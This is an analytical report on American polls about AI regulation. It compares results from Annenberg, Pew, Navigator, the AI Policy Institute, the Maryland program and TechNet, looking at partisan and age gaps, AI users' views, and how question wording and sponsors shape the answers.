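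AI regulation is still less partisan than most national issues. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

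Results for independents need more caution because the Annenberg Public Policy Center changed how it sorted respondents by party. In May, the center reported that 72% of independents in its spring survey thought the government had done too little. Its August report gives 61% for the same spring interviews. The center's *AI Topline*, from May, counts 115 independents because it places anyone who leans toward a party with that party. The August report counts 162, partly because it adds people who did not answer the question about party. It also gives 61% for the summer, so a reader who compared that figure with May's 72% would wrongly conclude that the share had fallen 11 points.

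### Did opinion move?

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Navigator Research: more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew Research Center: little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 62% (August 2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
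| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

Annenberg has the best evidence on short-term change, because 1,241 of the people it interviewed in the summer had also taken part in the spring. Comparing the two full samples gives a rise of 2.5 points in the share who said "too little" (95% range −2.1 to +7.2), while comparing each person's two answers gives a rise of 3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1). The second range is narrower because it isn't affected by differences between the people in the two samples.

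Both ranges include zero, so the rise could be chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* calls the 68% "unchanged from the spring". A small increase is still more likely than a decrease, because most of each range is above zero. In the same survey, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose by 12 points, far more than chance would explain.

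Although the total was stable, an estimated 27% of people changed their answer. This is a rough figure based on the width of Annenberg's second range, using the earlier formula for gaps within one sample and a design effect of 1.67. Roughly 15% of people moved to "too little" and 12% moved away from it, so most of the changes canceled out. Some people will have reconsidered, but others probably had no settled view and picked a different answer the second time.

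Navigator's six-point rise is only slightly more likely to be real. With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error for the change is about ±4.2 points for simple random samples, and about ±5.5 with the same design effect of 1.67. Support for more regulation rose from 63% to 74% among Democrats, compared with 52% to 56% among independents and 59% to 61% among Republicans. Only the Democrats' increase is large enough to distinguish from chance, so the polls are better evidence of a shift among Democrats than across the whole country.

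Navigator's other results show how easily a single poll can suggest a trend. In September, 42% of its respondents viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably. A month later the figures were 46% and 45%, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). The net figure, favorable minus unfavorable, rose by 10 points, from −9 to +1. Each person who switches sides changes the net figure twice, so its margin of error is about twice that of a single percentage. For the change between these two polls, the margin is about ±8 points for simple random samples and ±11 with a design effect of 1.67, so the rise could be due to chance. Trump's summit with AI leaders, which took place between the two polls, may also have had some effect.

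In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It had jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely known. In the three surveys since then, it has been 51%, 50% and 52%. So concern reached its present level well before the Johns Hopkins survey, and the headlines of 2025 and 2026 barely changed it.

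Quinnipiac's results are harder to reconcile with this. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. Pew found almost no change over a similar period. The difference may come from the answer choices. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and more than a third do. Someone in that group can become more worried and still choose the same answer. Quinnipiac asks people to choose between harm and good, so a small shift in view is more likely to change their answer.

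Pew's February poll and the AP-NORC Center's September poll also can't show whether opinion held steady, although the shares who find AI too fast were similar, at 63% and 64%. In Pew's poll, 16% chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one of its three main answers. If Pew's unsure respondents had needed to choose, some would surely have said "too quickly" and pushed the February figure above 63%. The share who find AI too fast could therefore even have fallen a little between February and September.

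The clearest changes were within the parties. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of people in the Rutgers surveys who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The overall share was almost unchanged at 46% because these changes offset each other. Pew Research Center (2025) had already found a similar pattern between 2023 and 2025, when concern about AI fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats.

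Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president between the first and last Rutgers surveys, and he has promoted AI enthusiastically. Many people may have adjusted their confidence in AI to match their confidence in the president, though the surveys can't establish the cause. Despite their greater confidence, 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, only five points below the share of Democrats. The shares of Republicans who trusted AI to act in the public interest and who wanted strict rules for it add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have held both views.

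## Whether AI users and enthusiasts also want regulation

In polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Navigator Research, people who used AI a lot were somewhat less likely than others to want more regulation, but most of them still wanted it. Both polls support the general finding that users want rules, which surprised the Johns Hopkins team, but neither asked about a right to a human.

### Comparing heavy users with everyone else

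The Annenberg Public Policy Center counts people as heavy users if they used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month. In the summer of 2026, 34% of adult citizens were heavy users. Another 21% had not used AI at all, and almost everyone else was a light user, who had used it between once and a few times.

| Government regulation of AI so far, June–July 2026 | Non-users (253) | Light users (583) | Heavy users (483) |
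|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users and non-users differ by 8 points on "too little". For two separate groups, the margin of error for a gap is

margin of error for the gap = 1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂) × √(design effect)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With the survey's design effect of 1.67, this comes to 1.96 × 0.036 × 1.29 = 0.091, or about ±9 points. So the 8-point gap could be chance. (The design effect describes the whole sample, and it could be somewhat higher or lower within each group.)

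The spring survey's results are clearer. Sixty percent of heavy users and 70% of light users said "too little", and each group had more than 500 people. Given the survey's design effect of 1.68, the margin of error on this 10-point gap was about ±7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Among non-users, 67% said "too little", but there were too few of them to distinguish their views from those of either group.

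Combining light users with non-users makes fuller use of the sample. In that comparison, heavy users were about 7 points less likely than everyone else to say "too little" in the summer, roughly equal to the margin of error, and about 9 points less likely in the spring. There probably is a small difference, although the two results aren't independent because most of the same people took part both times. Party doesn't explain the difference, because about a third of both Democrats and Republicans were heavy users in the summer.

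Heavy users differed from non-users mainly in that they were more content with the current rules. Few heavy users thought there was too much regulation. Non-users were the most likely to think so, as they had been in the spring. Some non-users may distrust government in general, and some may have been guessing, since 47% of them had heard little or nothing about AI.

In October, Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents. Navigator didn't define "frequent user", but in December 2025 Russell and colleagues used the term for people who used AI daily or weekly, about half of their sample. If frequent users were also about half of the October sample, about 70% of the other respondents would have wanted more regulation. That 8-point gap would match the one between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users.

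Navigator's figure for people who "love" AI, 57%, is less secure because the size of the group is unknown. With a design effect of 1.67, 57% is safely above half only if the group has at least about 320 people, roughly a third of Navigator's usual sample. The group was big enough if "love" means having a favorable view of AI, as nearly half of Navigator's respondents did, but probably too small if it means something stronger, since only 27% of respondents were more hopeful than anxious about AI. Russell and colleagues had also found a majority for more regulation among people with a favorable view of AI, however, so the 57% is probably not due to chance.

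### Users are more optimistic, but not about everything

Non-users and heavy users differ about three times as much in their outlook on AI as they do on regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that this gap remained after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When the researchers considered both how much people had heard about AI and how much they had used it, only use predicted a less negative outlook.

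| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

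The three groups answered almost identically on privacy and jobs, which may be why heavy users want regulation nearly as often as non-users do. Someone can find a chatbot useful, expect AI to be good for the country on the whole, and still want a law that stops companies from misusing personal data. Among heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little and only 29% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, so at least 34% said "too little" without expecting a negative effect.

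The Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) found similar limits to daily users' optimism. Among daily users, 53% thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, 12% thought it would make them better at this, and 46% expected it to make people better at solving problems. SSRS, which also conducts Annenberg's surveys, ran the survey for the institute, a nonprofit concerned with how technology is governed.

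Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of adults, which implies that about 51% of other adults were worried. This 3-point gap is within the margin of error, even before accounting for weighting.

The Rutgers survey also casts doubt on a stronger argument for regulation, that the people who know AI best are asking for it. Eighty-two percent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average, and respondents overall got 48%. Random guessing would get 50% right on average, though that comparison is unfair if respondents could also answer "not sure". Daily users' views are valuable because they have more experience of AI products, but they don't seem to know much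 more than other people about the technology.

### Whom heavy users trust on regulation

A May 2026 poll seems to suggest otherwise. Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults online for the Washington AI Network, a forum for people in government, business and civil society. It asked whose judgment on AI regulation they would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress. Adults overall chose the member of Congress by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure. Heavy AI users chose the chief executive by 44% to 34%, according to the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

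The network calls these people both "daily" and "heavy" users and defines them as the 18% who use AI several times a day, which is only about 270 respondents. The margin of error for a lead in a group this size is about ±10 points before weighting, and nearly ±14 with a design effect of 1.67. The 10-point lead could therefore be due to chance, and heavy users may not prefer the chief executive.

Heavy users trusted chief executives more than other people did. The published figures imply that about 22% of everyone else chose the chief executive, half the share among heavy users, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. But about 34% of both groups chose the member of Congress, and heavy users were less likely to be unsure.

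Other results from this poll suggest that its heavy users were unusually enthusiastic. Two-thirds of them supported a local data center, compared with 17% of heavy users in Annenberg's survey a few weeks later. Annenberg defined heavy users more broadly, but that can't account for the difference. Even if every supporter among its heavy users had used AI almost every day, support among people who used AI that often would have been only about 36%. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because Annenberg let people answer "neither", and Morning Consult also asked about data centers that came with benefits such as lower electric bills. The poll's heavy users may also have been unrepresentative.

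The Washington AI Network released the poll on the day of its AI Honors gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Scale AI. It does not say who paid for the poll. AI companies have an interest in a headline about frequent users trusting AI chief executives over Congress, but the network also published results less favorable to the sponsors. Only 13% of adults trusted AI chief executives "a lot" to make decisions about AI, and 34% trusted them "not at all". Independent scientists were the most trusted group, but they were not an option in the question about Congress.

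People can prefer a chief executive's judgment and still want more regulation. A heavy user might think that members of Congress don't understand AI but want them to pass a law, preferably after consulting someone who does. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of heavy users wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation, compared with 38% of non-users. The question offered only federal and state government as choices, so respondents could not say they would rather leave the matter to companies. Still, the results don't suggest that heavy users are especially reluctant to have the federal government in charge.

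Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide more direct evidence that wanting rules and trusting rule-makers are separate attitudes. They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, and asked how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was stronger among people who thought AI was risky and among those who knew more about it. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government made a significant difference. These estimates combine all seven countries, so the pattern among Americans could differ.

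American Democrats are a good example of people who want rules from a government they don't trust. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 74% of Democrats in Pew's February survey had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. If both figures are right, at least 54% of Democrats held both views.

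### Why the gaps don't show that using AI changes opinions

As in the Johns Hopkins survey, part of the 25-point gap in outlook probably exists because people who dislike AI avoid it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy were the next most common reasons.

Statistical controls don't solve this problem. Annenberg's researchers compared users and non-users of the same age, education, party and so on, but people who match on these traits can still differ in curiosity or in whether AI is useful in their job. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) includes a similar analysis of Pew data and describes it as exploratory, not as evidence of cause.

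*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) repeatedly interviewed 114 people over more than a year. Participants reported becoming more dependent on AI, but their positive attitudes toward it weakened, from an average score of 3.84 to 3.65, and so did their negative attitudes, from 3.45 to 3.17. This is some evidence against the idea that people simply grow fonder of AI as they come to rely on it. But the sample was small, and without a comparison group the study can't show whether their attitudes would have weakened anyway.

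Annenberg re-interviewed many more people (1,241). It could check whether those who began using AI more between the spring and the summer also changed their minds about regulation, but it hasn't published that comparison. Its published results by group don't show this, because people moved between groups. The share of people who were heavy users fell from 38% to 34%, and the correlation between people's reported use in the two surveys was only 0.66 (1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position). The share of heavy users who answered "too little" rose from 60% to 63%, but this could come entirely from a change in who counted as a heavy user.

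The best test would be an experiment that randomly assigned some people to use AI and others not to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes fairly close. Its researchers told participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned what they talked about and whether they typed or spoke. This design can show the effect of personal rather than impersonal conversations. To isolate the effect of using a chatbot at all, it would also need a group told not to use one. The researchers asked whether people would choose to talk to an AI or a human. They didn't ask about regulation, but others could use the same method to do so.

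Whether using AI lowers support for regulation may not matter much politically. Even if use caused the whole gap in Annenberg's summer survey and every American became a heavy user, the share saying the government had done too little would fall only from 68% to 63%.

### Young adults and older adults

The polls' results conflict more seriously on age. In the Johns Hopkins survey, young adults were more than twice as likely as older ones to feel positive about AI. In Annenberg's survey, young adults were about half as likely as older ones to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country. Annenberg's gap is unlikely to be chance, because it was 10 points, with a margin of about ±8, and it was 12 points in the spring.

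The table shows how the age pattern changes with the question. The older group is 60 and over in the Johns Hopkins survey and 65 and over in the others.

| Survey and subject | Positive, 18–29 | Positive, older | Negative, 18–29 | Negative, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins: outlook on AI | 41% | 18% | – | – |
| Pew Research Center, June: AI in daily life (more excited or more concerned) | 11% | 4% | 55% | 59% |
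| Gottfried and colleagues: effect on them personally over 20 years | 20% | 17% | 37% | 28% |
| Gottfried and colleagues: effect on society over 20 years | 14% | 15% | 48% | 35% |
| Annenberg: effect on the United States over 10 years | 11% | 21% | 47% | 30% |

Young adults were more positive than older adults about AI in daily life but more negative about its future effect on the country. Worry about jobs may be one reason for the negative view. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 63% of those 65 and over. Older people were also more likely to be unsure about AI's long-term effects, which lowers the shares of them giving positive and negative answers.

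Question wording probably explains the direction of the disagreement better than its size. No more than 20% of young adults were positive on any other question in the table. The remaining difference may come from the people Johns Hopkins surveyed, who were almost certainly volunteers. Russell and colleagues also surveyed volunteers, and they too found that younger Americans generally viewed AI more positively.

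Opt-in surveys, which people volunteer to take, are especially unreliable for young adults. Some respondents rush through the questions to earn a reward, and they often claim to be under 30. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a test in which 12% of supposed under-30s in an opt-in survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is practically zero. Respondents who rush tend to answer "yes" to almost anything, so they could make young people look keener on AI than they are.

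Bogus respondents are unlikely to explain the whole result, though. If 12% of the young people in the Johns Hopkins survey were bogus and all of them gave the positive answer, about 33% of the genuine ones would still have been positive, well above the 18% among older adults. SurveyUSA may also have removed some careless respondents before reporting the results.

The case for seeing young adults as natural AI enthusiasts has also weakened since 2024. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people 65 and over it was 59% in both years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who said AI does more harm than good rose from 27% to 47% over the same two years.

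Age also complicates the link between AI use and optimism about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 37% of under-30s were heavy users, compared with 21% of people 65 and over. If outlook depended only on how much people used AI, about 38% of the younger group and 42% of the older group would have expected a negative effect on the country. The actual figures were 47% and 30%, so other differences between young and old must matter more to their outlook than how much they use AI.

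Support for regulation varies much less with age. In the summer, 74% of under-30s and 70% of people 65 and over told Annenberg that the government had done too little. In the Vanderbilt poll, the shares who favored regulating AI were 56% and 58%, according to Axios. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, also found a preference for binding oversight across age groups in its own poll of likely voters, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

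People aged 30 to 49 were the least enthusiastic about regulation in both of Annenberg's surveys. In the spring, 57% of them said there was "too little", and in the summer 64% did. They were also the most likely to be heavy AI users (46% in the summer).

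## How support changes when questions name costs and alternatives

As far as the news coverage shows, the Johns Hopkins respondents judged each proposed rule by itself, and nobody asked what they would give up for a right to a human or whether they would prefer some other protection. Questions like this tend to produce high support for reasons that have little to do with AI. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding proposal because agreeing is polite and takes less thought. A description of a protection also brings to mind the harm it would prevent, while its drawbacks are harder to imagine. And someone can back every rule on a list without revealing which they would choose if they could have only one.

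Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development as a possible downside, but many Americans may welcome slower development. Other researchers have used harder tests of support, and the results depend a good deal on the test.

### Two kinds of question in one poll

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The respondents were volunteers from online panels, and the margin of error was ±4.2 points. The institute used several question formats, and *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

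Three questions asked whether people agreed with a statement. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Eight other questions described a proposal, gave one argument from supporters and one from critics, and then asked whether people supported it. Support for these proposals ranged from 55% for shared international safety standards to 71% for a bill requiring companies to test powerful systems before release.

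| Format (average result) | Questions | In favor | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 3 | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Support or oppose, after an argument from each side | 8 | 65% | 18% | 18% |

The 19-point drop only roughly measures the effect of the question format, because the proposals also differed. An off switch is harder to object to than an agreement with foreign governments. A cleaner test would randomly split a sample in two, ask both halves about the same proposal, and show the arguments to only one half.

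Small changes in a proposal also affected support. Support was 71% for the testing bill but only 59% for letting government experts test advanced models before release. Both questions included nearly the same two objections from critics, that testing would slow AI development and give the government too much power over it. The 12-point gap is too large to be chance (its margin of error is at most ±7 points, using the design effect of about 1.85 implied by the poll's published margin). One likely reason for the gap is that the bill would have companies run the tests instead of government experts.

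### Forced choices

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, so they can't agree with every statement they're shown. The institute used this format for its main results, but also let people say they were not sure.

| More popular option | Share | Less popular option | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for advanced AI | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Mandatory standards for advanced AI | 66% | Ban on building more powerful AI | 21% |
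| Ban on building more powerful AI | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| Local data centers, with AI safeguards | 73% | Local data centers, no AI-specific rules | 6% |
| No new local data centers | 57% | Local data centers, no AI-specific rules | 21% |
| Local data centers, with AI safeguards | 47% | No new local data centers | 38% |

Support for the same ban on more powerful AI was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban in the first but not in the second. The ban would last only until research showed that more powerful systems would be safe, so even the 63% figure does not measure support for stopping AI forever.

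Data centers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Support for keeping new ones out of the respondent's community fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. The fall was about as large among Democrats (63% to 44%) as among Republicans (49% to 29%). The institute says it put some questions to random parts of the sample, so different people may have answered the two versions. Whether or not they did, the margin of error for the fall is about ±8 points. The size of the fall is odd because the safeguards were things like security standards, transparency and retraining for workers. None concerned electricity bills, water or noise, the costs that neighbors of a data center might be expected to care about most.

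A right to a human could lose support in the same way. Suppose the Johns Hopkins team had offered a choice between that right and a rule that AI systems must pass an independent test before hospitals and benefits offices can use them. Some of the 79% who wanted a human in medical care would surely have chosen the test. They might still support the right, just as many people who preferred standards to a ban also preferred a ban to nothing. A legislator deciding which bill to write would want to know how many people prefer the test.

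The institute's strongest result, 78% to 8%, comes from a question that contains no argument against regulation, although the institute's report describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". The option for standards mentions preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. Under the option for no regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the makers of AI models would face no extra rules. That option doesn't mention faster innovation, lower prices or any other reason someone might choose it.

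Other questions presented the lighter approach more fairly. After reading that regulation could create red tape and slow innovation, and that advanced models might need a review like the one for new drugs, 68% of respondents chose a formal safety review and 20% chose "light-touch oversight". Respondents also preferred required review to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. These results are probably a better guide to public opinion than the 78%, and they still show a majority of more than two to one. The AI Policy Institute itself acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question.

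The institute also defends its choice of panel. In 2023, it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the answers were close. This is useful evidence about who answers the institute's surveys, but not about whether the wording favors regulation, because YouGov used identical wording.

### Briefings with arguments on both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents much more information. From July 30 to August 7, 2025, it surveyed 1,202 adults, again from opt-in panels, using a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes. According to its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side of the debate checked the briefings and arguments beforehand.

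Respondents first read about what AI can do, including finding tumors earlier than doctors and creating convincing fake videos. They then read a proposal to make AI programs pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. Five arguments for the proposal alternated with five against, and respondents rated how convincing each one was. Finally, they read the proposal again, rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, and said whether they favored it.

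In the full questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the arguments for testing convinced 77% to 84% of respondents, and the arguments against convinced 59% to 69%. The most convincing objection was that federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests. After considering the arguments, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

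The result was similar for a proposal to make AI companies tell the government, on request, what data they had trained a program on and how they had obtained it. One objection, which 59% of respondents found convincing, was that the government is prone to data breaches and could leak companies' secrets. Another, which 66% found convincing, was that the government should have to persuade a judge before demanding the information. Still, 74% favored the proposal, so at least 40% must have favored it despite finding the second objection convincing.

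A person can consistently think an objection has some force and still judge that the reasons on the other side are better. But this combination of views suggests that a fair amount of the support is lukewarm. On the acceptability scale, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 65% rated disclosure above 5, so at least 9% favored it while finding it no more than tolerable. The gap was the same size for testing, which 79% favored and 70% rated above 5.

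The arguments weren't perfectly matched. Three of the five for testing described harm that AI programs had already done, such as wrongly accusing thousands of people of unemployment fraud. None of the five against it described harm that regulation had done. Specific stories are often more persuasive than general principles, so this may have helped the proposal. But the objection always came second in each pair, so opponents had the last word before respondents decided.

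Comparing the Program for Public Consultation's surveys gives some idea of how the briefings affected support. The earliest results come from *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the latest from *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). In 2026, the program asked again about five of the same proposals, apparently in short questions without the full briefing.

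| Proposal | February 2024, with briefing | Summer 2025, with briefing | February 2026, short question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs before they make important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Let the government audit programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Label all public deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 81% | 74% | 79% |

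Average support for the five proposals was 78% in the 2025 survey and 80% in the 2026 one. If the briefings reduced support at all, the effect was small, probably because respondents read good arguments both for and against each proposal. The comparison is imperfect because opinion could have changed in the months between the surveys. (The 2024 survey also covered registered voters instead of all adults.) A better design would give the briefing to a random subset of respondents, or at least include a comparison group. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups in October 2025, when it brought together 202 people from across the country to discuss the proposals in Colorado's law on AI decisions. With so few participants, though, only a fairly large change in opinion would stand out from chance.

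Support looks much stronger in the Maryland surveys than in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where it averaged 65% on questions with arguments on both sides. Most of the difference comes from people who were not sure. The institute offered "not sure" as an answer, and about 18% chose it, while almost everyone in the Maryland surveys picked a side. Among people who picked a side in the institute's poll, an average of 78% were in favor, the same as in Maryland's 2025 survey.

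Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, support for testing rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats, opposite shifts that an overall average would not show. The federal government would be responsible for the tests, and the presidency had changed parties between the two surveys, as it had when the Rutgers surveys found a similar change. Even people who have read ten arguments about a proposal may partly judge it by who would carry it out.

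### Varying one feature at a time

A forced choice between two policies shows which one people prefer, but often not why. The institute's "government-led safety standards" differ from "company-led safety standards" both in who writes the rules and in who checks that companies follow them. A conjoint experiment can separate the effects of such features by having people choose between proposals whose features vary at random.

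Lundgren and Tallberg used this method in their seven-country survey, carried out in December 2025. Each proposal had three features:

- its purpose, which was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation
- its author, either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, either national or international

A computer chose the features of two proposals at random, and the respondent picked the one they preferred. Each person did this nine times, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short description of the benefits and risks.

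An invented example with just two features shows how this works. Suppose respondents see each of four kinds of proposal 100 times.

| Invented proposal | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, written by government | 100 | 62 |
| Safety, written by technology firms | 100 | 56 |
| Innovation, written by government | 100 | 44 |
| Innovation, written by technology firms | 100 | 38 |

People chose safety proposals 118 times out of 200 (59%) and innovation proposals 82 times out of 200 (41%). Half the proposals in each group came from government and half from firms, so the 18-point difference must be due to the proposals' purpose rather than who proposed them. People chose government proposals 53% of the time and firms' proposals 47% of the time, a difference of 6 points.

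If the researchers had shown only the first and last kinds of proposal, they would have found a 24-point gap between a government safety rule and an industry innovation rule, but they couldn't have told how much of the gap came from each feature. Many ordinary poll questions have this problem because the option for regulation combines several attractive features.

In the real experiment, the features didn't balance perfectly for every person, but they did across the whole sample. Random assignment also keeps some of respondents' habits from biasing the results. Respondents in the seven countries chose the first proposal 56% of the time, but every feature was equally likely to appear there, so the habit didn't favor any of them.

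The estimates for the American respondents were:

| Change to a proposal | Effect on its chance of being chosen | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +16.8 points | +15.3 to +18.3 |
| Technology firms instead of government | −2.8 points | −4.3 to −1.3 |
| International instead of national | +0.4 points | −0.9 to +1.7 |

A rule's purpose mattered about six times as much as who wrote it. According to these estimates, Americans would choose a national safety rule written by technology firms about 57% of the time, and a national innovation rule written by government about 43% of the time. They had no clear preference about the level at which rules are set, which fits with the fairly low support for international standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll. That poll included an argument about China carrying on without restrictions, which may have lowered support, but the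 experiment's proposals did not.

A proposal's author had a surprisingly small effect, given that the institute's respondents preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. Among respondents who picked a side in that poll, 72% chose government. In the experiment, the two proposals had the same author about 43% of the time, so the author couldn't affect the choice in those cases. When the authors differed, Americans chose the government's proposal only about 52% or 53% of the time.

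Careless answers can't explain much of this. They would pull the result toward 50%, and 43.5% of the American respondents failed a demanding attention check, an instruction in the middle of a long question to select only radio and TikTok as news sources. But even if everyone who failed had chosen at random, only about 54% of the rest would have chosen government. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that excluding everyone who failed the check barely changed the results across the seven countries.

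The wording is probably a better explanation. In the institute's question, companies would judge for themselves whether they were meeting their own standards, which sounds easy to abuse. The introduction to the conjoint experiment mentioned "private self-regulation by technology firms", but the proposals people compared named firms only as the developers of a regulation and didn't specify who would check compliance. Americans may therefore object more to companies checking their own work than to companies writing the rules. If so, the 62% is good evidence that people want outside enforcement, but weaker evidence that they want officials to write the standards.

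People in the experiment who chose the safety proposal often had to reject the one for innovation, so the result for safety is more convincing than answers to a simple question about whether safety matters. The experiment is weaker evidence of support for a right to a human, because it did not cover medicine, courts or schools, and a person who wants a rule to protect "people's safety" could have almost any rule in mind.

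### How sponsors' wording changes the result

Groups that oppose some kinds of AI regulation also commission polls, which tend to ask about innovation, China and how many different laws a company would have to follow. TechNet, a network of technology executives, wants one national AI policy instead of separate state rules. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) surveyed 1,978 registered voters through the polling company Morning Consult from November 22 to 24, 2025. Asked to choose between two options, "even if neither is exactly right", 71% chose a single national policy and 29% chose 50 states setting their own policies.

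Just before this question, respondents had said how concerned they were that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race, and whether a single national standard was important for keeping the country competitive. They then answered 12 more questions, only one of which included an argument for letting states lead. Most of the others included reasons to prefer national rules, such as helping startups or keeping up with China. When TechNet repeated the original choice, 75% wanted a national policy. TechNet's list of key findings begins with the 75% and leaves out the 71%.

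The rise was only 4 points, though it was probably not due to chance. The two options offered seem to have affected the answers much more than a long run of one-sided statements did. TechNet had found almost the same result in an earlier poll of 2,056 voters that June. The headline figure in TechNet's *New Poll* (2025) was 76% support for a national policy "after hearing about options".

TechNet also changes the meaning of one question in its list of findings. It reports that 68% of voters believe state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards". Few people would want a city council to set national security standards, whatever they thought of state AI laws.

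Common Sense Media, which campaigns for AI safeguards and children's safety online, got very different results when it polled voters on the same issue. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and 59% opposed a proposal in a federal budget bill to stop states from regulating it for ten years. Common Sense Media, too, used wording that helped its side. When told that stopping the states could weaken protections for children and teenagers, 70% of voters said Congress should not do it.

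The same public could have given all these answers, because the polls offered different choices. Half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents chose a compromise that TechNet left out, which was to let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules, 16% wanted to stop them from regulating AI at all, and 14% were not sure. Given only TechNet's two options, most of those who chose the compromise would probably have picked the national policy. The compromise group and the 16% together make up 66% of voters, which is close to TechNet's 71%, and some of the 14% would have joined them.

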